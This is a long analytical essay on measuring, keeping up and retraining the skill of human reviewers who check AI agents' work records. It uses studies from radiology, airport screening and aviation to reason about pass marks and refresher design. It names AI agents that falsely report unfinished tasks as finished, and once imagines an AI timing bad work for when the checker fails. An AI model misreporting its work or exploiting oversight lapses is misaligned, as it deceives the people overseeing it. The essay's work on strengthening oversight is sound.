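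Those programmers did improve after the researchers showed them their results halfway through. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. They may have improved partly through practice and partly because they had learned that someone was checking their work.

Their alertness may also have faded quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. But if a recent failure does briefly sharpen attention, a test in which every other record is faulty would keep reviewers far more alert than their normal work does.

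Reviewers may instead resent losing the assistant and put in little effort, as some people seem to have done in Liu and colleagues' chatbot experiments. The company can check for this by adding a few records with glaring faults, such as an error message just before the agent reports success. A reviewer who misses several of these faults probably isn't reading the records. The company should leave these records out of the scoring, because they are so easy that they would raise the other reviewers' scores.

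It could also offer a small bonus for correct verdicts in one of each reviewer's two test sessions, chosen at random. If reviewers catch 82% of faults with the bonus and 70% without it, lack of effort explains at least some of the misses in the session without the bonus. The 82% is the better estimate of what reviewers can do, though the 70% may be closer to what they would do in ordinary work, without a bonus.

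### When faults are rare

Half the records in the company's test are faulty, so the test gives a precise score for a reasonable amount of reading. The real share is far lower in many kinds of oversight. People miss more targets when targets are rare, a finding psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

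Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether this also happens to experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the cases contained cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were found by all six.

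The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is waiting for the result. The radiologists also wrongly flagged fewer healthy cases at work (20%) than in the session (27%). That difference was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with radiologists having become more reluctant to report a cancer.

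The measures d′ and c help separate people's ability to judge cases from their reluctance to call them unhealthy. The published rates give a d′ of about 1.37 at work and 1.79 in the session. That gap could easily be chance, and pooling the verdicts of 14 people lowers the figure for work. The threshold c was 0.44 higher at work (0.16) than in the session (−0.28), which means people were more inclined to call cases healthy at work.

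A much larger body of evidence supports this reading. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people became much more inclined to answer "nothing there" (g = 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed (g = 0.13, confidence interval including zero). Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The average shift is probably an overestimate, since smaller studies reported larger shifts, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

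So a d′ measured on a half-faulty test may hold up fairly well in live work, while the hit rate may not. As a hypothetical example, imagine that the company's agents improve until they falsely report only 1% of tasks as finished. In 10,000 records there are then 100 false reports. A reviewer with the team's d′ of 2.12 could do any of the following, depending only on her threshold:

| Her threshold in live work | False reports caught, out of 100 | Sound records rejected, out of 9,900 | Share of her rejections that are correct |
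|---|---|---|---|
| The same as on the test | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| Higher by 0.44, like the radiologists' | 66 | 422 | 13% |
| Set to make as few mistakes as possible | 14 | 6 | 68% |

If she keeps the threshold she used on the test, 93% of the work she sends back is fine, and her colleagues will soon complain. If she moves it as far as the radiologists did, she falls below the company's required 70%, although her test score was 80%. The last row shows a more extreme case, a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible. She would approve nearly everything, be right 99% of the time, and miss 86 of the 100 false reports. At the company's present rate of one false report in ten, a reviewer with the same goal would catch about half of the false reports.

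Real reviewers may not shift this much. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, and reviewers seldom get such feedback. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. When one category became rarer, people stretched it to include items they had previously left out. A reviewer who did this would start rejecting behavior that is unusual but harmless. All of these experiments used images or other brief items, so a company can't learn from them what happens when people read long records of an agent's work.

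The company can partly measure how the rarity of faults affects detection. To include 40 faulty records at a rate of 1%, a test would need 4,000 records, which is too many to read. Instead, each of the twenty reviewers could judge 50 records, only five of them faulty, without knowing the proportion. That would give 100 verdicts on faulty records, enough to notice if the share caught fell from 80% to 65%. The drop at 1% would probably be larger, because larger changes in rarity go with larger shifts in reviewers' threshold for calling a record faulty.

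Asking reviewers to be careful is unlikely to solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Wandering attention may be part of the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. A reviewer whose mind wanders during a long run of sound records may therefore miss a flawed one without having lost any skill.

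### Fictional weapons in real baggage

Airports test security officers without announcing it and with a more realistic share of faults. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of between 1% and 4% of real passengers' bags. An officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. If it was, the officer must look at the bag again without it; otherwise, someone searches the bag. The system records each fictional item as found or missed.

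In the European Union, screening officers whose hit rate on threat image projection falls below a minimum must take extra training. UK regulation also provides for the system in cabin baggage screening, and QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* reports that the company has supported it for more than 20 years. Threat image projection is probably the longest-running practice that resembles a test of overseers during normal work.

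The best evidence on what the scores mean comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analyzed 1.2 million fictional items shown to 728 officers at one airport over four years. They compared the officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past the same officers. Officers found 79% of the real items. The odds of finding a real item were about 1.48 times as high for each standard deviation increase in an officer's score on fictional items. An officer one standard deviation above average would therefore find about 85% of real items, compared with 79% for a typical officer.

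That relationship is useful but modest, and earlier results were less consistent. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mitroff and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. The airport's officers also found a larger share of the fictional items than of the real ones. Scores on planted cases can therefore help identify stronger and weaker officers, but they can also exaggerate the share of real items that officers overall would catch.

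Identifying them takes many cases. Researchers measure this with reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. At this airport, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 fictional items per officer in the first half-year. The usual recommendation is at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 items. A standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test:

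r₂ = k · r₁ ÷ [1 + (k − 1) · r₁]

Here r₁ is the present test's reliability, r₂ is the new test's reliability, and k is the new test's length divided by the present test's length. The invented company's test has 40 faulty records, so k is 40/93, or 0.43, and r₂ is 0.50. If the reviewers differed from one another as much as the airport's officers did, about half of the variation in their hit rates would be due to luck. The company shouldn't use a single test to decide which reviewers are weakest.

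Reliability at the airport fell over the four years, even though the measurements became more precise. As the average hit rate rose to around 90%, officers' scores became more alike, and it took 189 items to reach a reliability of 0.7. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already recommended combining large amounts of data and using a large, representative library of images. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the hit rate rose because of greater skill or familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but officers could see many of the others repeatedly.

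Critics have focused on whether the images look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 officers to rate 600 of them. The officers judged 34% unrealistic, either because the item was badly placed or because no attacker would hide it there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images where the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag. An officer could score well by noticing such flaws and still miss a real weapon.

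The system at the airport Buser and colleagues studied also gave no usable false-alarm rate, because it recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and officers reject many bags for other reasons, such as a bottle that is too large. An officer who became more willing to stop bags would therefore appear to have become more skilled.

The invented company could borrow the method and avoid some of these faults. Each week, it would turn off the assistant's help for ten records in each reviewer's ordinary queue. Most would be live tasks, which the assistant would still check in the background, sending any flags to a colleague before the work goes out. Once every two weeks, one of the ten would be a copy of an old faulty record. Reviewers would have agreed to this in advance but wouldn't know which records were copies. After six months, the team would have judged 260 planted faults under nearly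 normal conditions. If reviewers catch 80% of faults in the announced test but 65% of equally difficult faults in their queue, 65% is the better forecast of their unaided work. The gap would combine the effects of faults being rarer in the queue and of reviewers knowing about the test, but the forecast doesn't require the company to separate the two.

### Do test scores predict real work?

Breast screening offers evidence because its professionals take regular tests and their real results are also recorded. Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the United Kingdom must take part in the PERFORMS scheme. Twice a year they judge a set of 60 cases, which includes many more cancers than 60 routine cases would.

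Chen, James and colleagues (2021) compared the cancers that 536 readers missed on these tests with the cancers they missed in actual screening. The correlation was 0.23, so differences in test results account for only about 5% of the variation in screening results. The underlying relationship is probably stronger, because cancers are rare and a reader's miss rate in screening depends heavily on luck. If only half of the variation in each measure reflected real differences between readers, the true correlation would be 0.46.

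The same study found no significant difference in the rate of missed cancers between readers who interpreted more than 1,500 cases a year and other readers. A company therefore shouldn't assume that reviewers who handle the most records have kept the best judgment.

Another comparison, by some of the same researchers, had a similar result. In *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (2019), Chen, James and colleagues divided 447 readers into four groups according to how many cancers they detected and how many women they recalled for more tests in real screening. Readers with high detection rates had better test scores than those who detected few cancers and recalled many healthy women. Going by the published statistics, differences between the four groups account for only about 4% of the variation in test scores.

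A smaller study, *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, reported much stronger relationships. It followed 41 readers from before the year they first took such a test until after it. Those who found more cancers on the test later improved more in real screening. The correlation was 0.69, though with 41 readers the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8. But readers who wrongly flagged more healthy cases on the test also tended to improve more, so some of the improvement may have come from readers who were more willing to recall women rather than better at recognizing cancer.

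The two larger studies compare readers with one another. The invented company cares more about whether a drop in one team's scores predicts worse performance in that team's real work, which none of these studies tested. A measure can rank people fairly well and still track change poorly, for example if everybody gets used to the test.

The company can't settle the question with its own data either, because it would need about 146 reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.23. It can at least keep a list of real faults that surface later and check whether the reviewers who approved them had low scores. A group of companies that used the same cases could run a proper study.

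### Learning the test, and faults nobody planted

Tests can change what people look for. In *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (2023), Chen, James and colleagues describe a special set of cases intended to reduce unnecessary recalls. The 317 readers who also took the ordinary tests before and after this set had a significantly lower recall rate afterwards. A company could cause a similar change by accident if its test cases overrepresent one kind of fault.

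Planted cases can have a narrow effect, as Becker and colleagues' experiments show. Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10% of the displays. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra displays, each containing a target, and told the students afterwards where it had been. When every extra display contained the same target, students became better at finding that target in the ordinary displays but no better at finding the other one. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the target planted more often, which may explain the result.

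If this carries over to reviewing, reviewers whose regular assessments include many disabled tests will get better at finding disabled tests. Their scores will rise, and their real hit rate for that fault may rise too, but they will be just as likely as before to miss an invented result. The company should report scores by kind of fault and describe any rise after feedback as improvement on the tested kinds.

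It can also estimate how much of the real problem its test covers. Two experts, who haven't seen the list of planted faults, separately read the same 200 ordinary records from before review. In this invented example, one expert finds 12 false reports and the other finds 10, and six of these are the same. The second expert found half of the first expert's 12. If that is how often the second expert finds any false report, the 10 found represent about half of the total:

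estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Between them, the experts found 16 false reports, and both probably missed about four more, for an estimated total of 20. If 10 of the 16 are of kinds the company plants in its tests, the test covers about half of that total. Reviewers who catch 80% of those kinds can be counted on to catch only about 40% of all false reports, though they may also notice some of the other kinds. The estimate assumes that whether one expert finds a false report is unrelated to whether the other does. If both tend to overlook the same kind, the true total is higher and the test covers an even smaller share of it.

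### What a good or bad score allows the company to conclude

Reviewers can't get a high d′ by being lazy. If the cases haven't leaked and contain no signs of editing, a good score shows that the reviewers can recognize the tested kinds of fault when they are looking for them. But 80% on the announced test is closer to an upper limit for live work than to a forecast, because the reviewers were alert and faults were common. To forecast live performance, the manager should use results from the ordinary queue, or assume a figure below 80% until those results exist.

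A bad score has more possible explanations. It shows that these reviewers did not catch enough faults under the test's conditions, so the company shouldn't rely on them as the only check while it investigates. But the company can't yet conclude that they lack the skill. If they also missed the glaring faults, or improved sharply when offered a bonus, the problem is more likely to be effort. If d′ is high but the hit rate is low, they are too reluctant to reject. Once the company has ruled out these explanations, it can conclude that the reviewers lack the skill. To conclude that they once had it, the company also needs a better score from an earlier test.

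A bad score is particularly worrying if the reviewers were trying and half the records were faulty. Those conditions should have made them more willing to reject records than they are at work, so they may well do worse on live records without the assistant.

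## Setting a pass mark and rebuilding weak skills

The pass mark has to exceed the company's minimum by as much skill as the reviewers will lose before retraining can help. At month 6 the invented company's reviewers, working without the assistant, catch 70% of the tasks falsely reported as finished and reject 10% of the sound ones, which exactly meets the minimum. If their skill is still fading, they will soon fall below it, and retraining takes time to arrange and even longer to work.

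### Calculating the reserve

Gan and Gan give a formula for this reserve. As before, skill here means squared d′ minus the squared d′ of someone untrained:

starting skill ≥ required skill ÷ q^(L − 1)

Here q is the share of skill that survives each period, and L is the number of periods before newly started training first helps. The exponent is L − 1 because the first decision comes now, before any skill has faded.

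In their illustration, the requirement is 1, people lose 10% of their skill per period, and training takes four periods to help. The team has to cover the present decision and the next three:

| Starting skill | Now | After 1 period | After 2 periods | After 3 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1 |

A team that starts at 1 fails the requirement after one period, while a team that starts at 1.372 meets it throughout.

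Suppose the invented company sets its pass mark before the first test. It assumes that reviewers lose 10% of their skill per quarter and that retraining takes three quarters to help, since someone has to build new cases and find time for the sessions. Gan and Gan suggest estimating this lag from how long new trainees take to become competent, which errs on the safe side. The company takes 0.25 as an untrained person's squared d′ and calculates:

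1. Catching 70% of faults while rejecting 10% of sound tasks means a d′ of 1.81, or 3.26 squared. Subtracting 0.25 leaves a required skill of 3.01.
2. With a lag of three quarters, skill fades for two quarters before the last decision that training can't help. Dividing 3.01 by 0.9² gives a starting skill of 3.72.
3. Adding back 0.25 and taking the square root gives a d′ of 1.99. At the same false-alarm rate, that means catching 76% of the faults.

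The first result, 80%, passes, but the second, 70%, doesn't. Without help, a team at 70% would drop to about 67% after one quarter and 64% after two, and the training would begin to work only then.

A team that passes may still need to start training before the next test. At the assumed rate, a team that catches 80% stays above the minimum for a little over three quarters, so training that starts now would arrive just in time. If the company waited six months for the second test, the team would be down to about 68% by month 12, with the training still a quarter away. The team would need to start at 82% for the company to be able to wait, because its margin above the minimum would also have to last through the six months before the next test.

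The pass mark depends heavily on the two assumptions:

| Skill lost per quarter | Training helps after 2 quarters | After 3 quarters | After 5 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 73% | 76% |
| 10% | 73% | 76% | 82% |
| 16% | 75% | 80% | 89% |

The last row matters because the invented team fell from 80% to 70% in six months, which implies a loss of about 16% per quarter. At that rate, the first result only just passed. The estimate is very uncertain, but the company should at least calculate its next pass mark using quarterly losses of both 10% and 16%.

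A team needs a further margin above 76% because its score depends partly on luck. The team's average d′ has a standard error of about 0.08 on a single test, so a team that scores exactly 76% has about an even chance of being worse than that. It would need to score about 80% to be 95% sure of having the reserve. The company should also apply the pass mark to whichever result best predicts live work. If reviewers catch fewer planted faults in their ordinary queue than on the announced test, the queue result must reach 76%.

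A team needs less reserve if training already under way will take effect in time, or if people get practice working unaided while the assistant is down. Staff turnover increases the reserve needed, because people who leave take their skills with them, which lowers q.

Gan and Gan also show why a company shouldn't leave the reserve to ordinary cost-cutting. They simulated organizations that minimized the combined cost of maintaining skill and letting errors through. The one with the best automated checker stopped all routine practice because rare failures added little to its average costs. It caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5% when the checker first failed. An organization with a weaker checker caught 86.8% while it worked and 75.0% when it first failed. These are simulated results, and the gap after failure narrowed to 6 points after ten periods because rebuilding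 began at once. But a good average would help little if an attacker, or an AI system trying to get bad work approved, could choose the moment. A fixed minimum applies at all times and doesn't require anyone to guess how often the assistant will fail.

### Responding to a low score

The invented company decides on its responses before the first test, so that nobody can argue about them once the results are in:

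| Faults the team catches unaided | Response |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | Hold regular refreshers and keep to the test schedule |
| 76% to 80% | The same, with a retest on spare cases within a few weeks |
| 70% to 76% | Start retraining now and prepare other safeguards |
| 70% or less | Put other safeguards in place at once, then retrain |

The percentages apply only if reviewers still reject about 10% of sound tasks. If that rate has changed, the company should first convert the result to d′.

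A retest is the mildest response, but it is easy to misuse. A team that on average catches 73% of faults will eventually score 76% by chance if it can keep retaking the test. The company should average the original result and the retest instead of keeping the better one.

The company should be more cautious about acting on a single reviewer's score. Earlier calculations suggested that about half of the variation between reviewers' hit rates on one test is luck. A second test of the same length would cut that to a third, and four tests, or 160 faulty records, would cut it to a fifth, the level researchers usually accept when a score has consequences for a person. Until then, the company shouldn't demote anyone for a low score, but it can offer a refresher or a colleague's help, which does little harm if the score was only bad luck. If a reviewer approves nearly everything, however, the company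 should step in at once.

Retraining won't help in time for next week's tasks, so a team at or below the minimum needs protection in the meantime. One option is to reject more tasks. In Gan and Gan's model, an organization that caught 50.0% of errors without its checker caught 78.9% once it accepted false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%. If the invented team rejected 20% of sound tasks instead of 10%, it would catch 83% of the false reports at its current skill level. In a month with 1,000 tasks, 100 of them falsely reported as finished, it would catch 13 more false reports and send back 90 more sound tasks. After two more quarters of fading skill, the team would still catch about 79% of the false reports.

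Telling people to be more suspicious may not have much effect. But the reviewers already record how sure they are, so the company can treat their least confident approvals as rejections and have someone recheck those tasks.

The company could also add a second check. If two reviewers each catch 70% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of faults get past both, though together they would also reject 19% of the sound tasks. In practice their misses will be related, because some faults are hard for everybody, so the company should measure what pairs actually catch. A different AI checker could replace the second reviewer, provided the company has scored it on adjudicated cases.

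Reduced authority means limiting what the reviewers may approve alone. They might keep approving internal tools, where mistakes are easy to undo, and pass payment software to a specialist. Under supervised review, an experienced colleague reads the same records and compares verdicts with the reviewer before anything goes out. This protects the work and trains the reviewer, but it takes time from the people who are hardest to replace. The company can also delay a decision until a later round of testing has finished, or stop the agents altogether. Gan and Gan point out that with enough of these protections, the human reserve can be small or even zero. A protection only counts if it is available in time, so the company can't rely on a specialist who is on leave for a month.

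### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Two industries already combine required practice with testing. *Conditions of licenses*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires operators at US nuclear power plants to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter to keep an active license. Before they can resume, operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of shift work under the direction of a qualified operator, including a full tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over a shift.

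Under the shift rule, a quiet shift counts as much as an eventful one, so the rule alone wouldn't prepare operators for an accident. The requalification rules in eCFR separately require every operator to pass a written examination and an annual operating test. Operators also practice a list of unusual events, some every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, such as control rods that won't move. They can do much of this on a simulator. After a failure, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may require the operator to complete more training, and prove it, before returning to duty.

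Under these rules, senior operators get credit for the practice events if they direct someone else's actions at the controls. That may suit a job that consists of directing people, but a similar rule for AI overseers could give reviewers credit for watching the assistant do the checking, even though watching may weaken their skill.

The reactor rules may soon change. In September 2026 the NRC proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026).

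Gan and Gan describe a simpler US rule for airline pilots, who must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. In a study of 126 airline pilots that they cite, recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flight experience did, which gives some support for counting recent practice. But three landings are a poor measure of how well a pilot handles the rest of a flight by hand. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying. Three years later, a government auditor found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots actually flew manually.

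Practicing just enough to meet a minimum may also be a poor substitute for real work. Gawron describes a 1967 comparison of 176 military pilots. Those who flew only to stay proficient had more deficiencies than those with regular flying duties, especially those who had done so for two years or more. Pilots were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

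Gan and Gan suggest that organizations borrow all three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return. They would base the minimum on what people can detect rather than on hours. The invented company already switches off the assistant for ten records a week in each reviewer's queue, or about 130 a quarter. It could require each reviewer to complete at least 100 of these. Anyone who falls short, perhaps after a long leave, would work alongside a colleague for a week before approving tasks alone. Both 100 and 130 are guesses. If unaided scores keep falling among reviewers who meet the requirement, the requirement is too low or the practice is the wrong kind.

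The company should count only records that the reviewer judged before anyone else's opinion was available. Hours logged in the review software would be easier to collect, but a reviewer can spend many of those hours confirming what the assistant has flagged.

### Designing a refresher

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. One review that Gawron cites found that people typically regained their earlier level in fewer than half the practice trials of their original training. In a study that tested commercial pilots in flight, the pilots needed 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air to regain proficiency. These tasks mostly involve movement and fixed procedures, so reviewers may need longer. Army personnel who took a refresher did better than others on only some tasks.

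A short practice session can make a large difference. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, trained 81 students in 27 teams of three on a simulated oil-rig rescue. After an average of 73 days without practice, the teams returned for missions of at most ten minutes each. In some teams, each member first worked alone and handled every role. The other teams began by working together. Teams whose members had first worked alone lost less of their team skill, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. Starting with team practice didn't protect individual skill in the same way. The figure is rough because there were so few teams, but it is a reason to have reviewers practice alone before they discuss cases in pairs, where one person can leave the hard part to the other.

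The company could make the practice easy or hard. The evidence that desirable difficulties improve later performance is much stronger for some kinds than for others.

Retrieval practice, in which people produce an answer before seeing it, has the best support. In the meta-analyses of practice tests described earlier, the benefit ranged from about 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, and richer practice, such as detailed explanations after each answer, helped people apply what they had learned to new situations. In a refresher, reviewers would therefore judge a whole record and write down their reasons before reading a detailed explanation. A lecture on common faults would be quicker, but reviewers would probably learn less from it.

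Spreading practice over several days or weeks is common advice, but the older studies of physical skills in Gawron's review gave mixed results. Two found no difference between concentrated and spread-out practice, and another found concentrated practice better on most measures. In one study, weekly rehearsal over a six-week gap worked better than a single warm-up after two weeks, but the weekly group also practiced more. The invented company spreads its refresher over six weeks mainly because that fits more easily around reviewers' work, though it may also help them remember.

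**Mixing fault types.** Shea and Morgan's experiment, in which people practiced movements in mixed order, supports mixing disabled tests, invented results and skipped checks in a single session. Mixing is also closer to real work, because a reviewer who spends an hour on disabled tests knows what to look for in the next record, and in real work she never does. A 1972 review cited by Gawron concluded that specific training is best for a single specific task, while more general training is better for tasks with some uncertainty, at least as the amount of training increases. Overseers face a lot of uncertainty, so this conclusion also favors mixing. But the evidence on mixing comes from tasks much simpler than reading an agent's work record, so the company can't use it to predict how much reviewers will improve.

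**Judging before seeing the assistant's verdict** seems the most natural difficulty to add to an overseer's daily work. But in the closest evidence, an experiment Trattner describes on health claims, judging first brought no detectable benefit eight days later. People had practiced on only ten claims, though, and months of practice might produce a different result. A reviewer who has already written "reject" will at least notice when the assistant disagrees, so the company can reasonably adopt judging first for that purpose, without assuming that it preserves skill.

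### When difficulty only gets in the way

Making practice harder sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't, and Gawron's review has examples of both. In a 1963 experiment, 142 students practiced tracking a target, some of them on a display with visual noise. The noise caused more errors, but after a break the students who had trained with it made fewer errors than the others. In a 1964 experiment, people tracked a target with either normal or reversed controls. Those who used the reversed controls, which made the task harder, did worse and also forgot more. In a 1967 study, doing a second task at the same time also reduced retention.

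A useful rule is to keep a difficulty if overcoming it takes the same thinking as the job. A reviewer practices her job when she has to work out which of an agent's 40 claims is unsupported, but if she has to answer messages while she reads, she is mostly practicing something else. A time limit is useful if it matches the time she has at work, but if she gets only two minutes for a long record, she will learn to guess.

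The difficulty also has to suit the person. A new reviewer who has never seen an invented test result has nothing to recall, and an hour of failure with no explanation would teach her little. She should start with a few worked examples and clear cases, one fault at a time. In one older experiment on a procedure, rehearsing part of the task or a simplified version worked better than rehearsing the whole task, although the whole worked better for a tracking task. Very well-trained people may gain little from any of this, since in the tracking experiment rehearsal made no difference for people who had ten days of original training.

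For the invented team, a refresher might look like this:

| Week | What reviewers do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge six records alone, with one fault type at a time for newer reviewers, then read a full explanation of each | Relearn the basic checks |
| 2 and 3 | Judge eight mixed records a week, half of them sound, and write reasons before getting feedback | Choose the right check without a hint |
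| 4 | Discuss the records that caused the most disagreement | Learn how other people search |
| 6 | Judge eight records from an unfamiliar project, including one new kind of fault | Apply the checks more widely |

Half the records in the mixed sessions are sound, so that reviewers don't simply learn to reject more. None of the records come from the case sets the company uses for scoring.

### Testing the refresher later, on new cases

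Reviewers will probably do well at the end of the refresher, but that shouldn't reassure the company much, because they are warmed up, the explanations are fresh, and they know which faults the trainer tends to pick. In the experiment with visual noise, anyone who had compared the two groups during training would have dropped the noise, even though training with it turned out to work better. Arthur and colleagues make the more general point that the training that helps people most at first may not be the training they retain best.

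The test must use new cases because a reviewer who remembers that the database agent only counted rows can reject that record without having regained any skill. It should also include a kind of fault that the refresher didn't cover, in case reviewers have improved only on the kinds they practiced.

Luck can also mislead a company that retrains only its lowest scorers. When half of the variation in scores is luck, reviewers who scored 20 points below average will, on average, score only about 10 points below it next time, even without retraining. A company that retrained them might credit the refresher with that 10-point improvement.

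The invented company avoids this by retraining everyone in two random groups of ten. The first group starts now and the second waits, while the extra safeguards protect live work. Both groups take an unaided test on new cases six weeks after the first group finishes. Suppose the results are these:

| Faults caught, with 10% of sound tasks rejected | Before | Last day of the refresher | Six weeks later |
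|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained group | 70% | 86% | 77% |
| Waiting group | 70% | No test | 69% |

On its last day, the refresher seemed to have added 16 points. Six weeks later, the retrained group is 8 points ahead of the other group. That is encouraging, but with ten people in each group, a gap of about 9 points could arise by chance. The company should therefore check whether the second group improves by a similar amount after its own refresher. It should also include both groups in the next regular test, because the gain may fade within six months.

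If the refresher's effect lasts, the pass mark could also drop. The company had assumed that retraining takes three quarters to help. Now that the cases and sessions exist, it might take only two, which would lower the pass mark from 76% to 73% at the original rate of loss. The company shouldn't make that change based on the last-day scores, because they don't show whether reviewers can still find the faults after the training ends.

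## What testing costs an oversight team

The invented company estimates that it spends about 800 hours a year on testing, or 2.5% of its reviewers' working time. Reported times for similar work suggest that the true figure could be more than twice as high if its agents leave long records.

### The basic budget

The company counts 1,600 working hours a year for each of its twenty reviewers, or 32,000 in all. Each reviewer takes two 80-case tests a year. At six minutes a case, each test takes a full eight-hour day. The company also builds 160 new cases a year, at three hours each.

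| Cost | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the tests | 20 reviewers × 2 tests × 8 hours | 320 |
| Building and adjudicating cases | 160 cases × 3 hours | 480 |
| Total | | 800 |

The three hours cover both the sound and the faulty version of a case. The writer spends an hour and a half verifying the original record, planting the error and rerunning the agent's work. Four adjudicators, two for each version, take 15 minutes each. Pilot testing and corrections take the remaining half hour.

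Changing one or two of these assumptions gives very different totals:

| Change | Hours a year | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| One test a year, with 80 new cases | 400 | 1.3% |
| No change | 800 | 2.5% |
| 20 unfamiliar cases added to each test | 1,000 | 3.1% |
| 12 minutes to judge a case | 1,120 | 3.5% |
| 6 hours to build a case | 1,280 | 4.0% |
| 20 minutes to judge a case | 1,547 | 4.8% |
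| 20 minutes to judge and 6 hours to build | 2,027 | 6.3% |

For a team this small, the total depends most on the time needed to build a case. Doubling that time adds 480 hours, while doubling the time needed to judge a case adds 320. A larger team can share the same cases, so building them still takes 480 hours, but total judging time grows with the number of reviewers. It reaches 480 hours at 30 reviewers and 3,200 hours at 200.

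Assuming two tests a year is also a simplification. Under the company's staggered schedule, each reviewer takes four tests in 18 months, which raises testing time to about 427 hours a year and requires some extra cases.

### Reported times for similar work

Six minutes per case is probably too short. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), human reviewers took 8 to 12 minutes to check an agent's record for invented information, even with an AI model's evaluation to guide them. In *Counsel* (2026), experienced data scientists needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service record and 30 for a data-analysis record, although they only had to judge errors that an AI model had already flagged. Annotators in *TRAIL* (2025) took 30 to 40 minutes to mark every error in a record. The company's reviewers only accept or reject each record, which is less work than marking every error, but they have no flags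 to guide them.

Some records are much longer. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), the records of failed searches by AI agents averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 49,000 words. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take more than three hours. The researchers called reading each record in full "prohibitively slow" and had an AI model suggest where to look, which an unaided test can't allow. The company could keep to six minutes per case by using short records or excerpts. But reviewers might do well on excerpts and still miss faults in full records, where they have to find the important passage themselves. If each case took 20 minutes instead, each test would take nearly 27 hours.

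Reported times for building cases vary even more, because "case" can mean very different things. For *LexPilot* (2026), two legal experts wrote 72 short requests for legal advice in 14 hours, or about 12 minutes each. For *PLawBench* (2026), experts spent an average of three hours writing each question from real legal documents. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports 40 hours for each task in a test of AI coding. At that rate, 160 cases would take 6,400 hours. Planting an error in an existing record should take far less time, since nobody has to design a programming task and a way to grade every possible solution.

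Adjudication is the weakest part of the company's estimate. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), professional annotators took about an hour to check each of an AI judge's verdicts on coding agents' work. If each of the company's four adjudicators needed an hour instead of 15 minutes, a case would take six hours. Real faults can be even harder to adjudicate than planted ones, because nobody knows in advance where they are. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of annotators independently looked for the step that had caused an agent to fail, and they agreed only 40.3% of the time.

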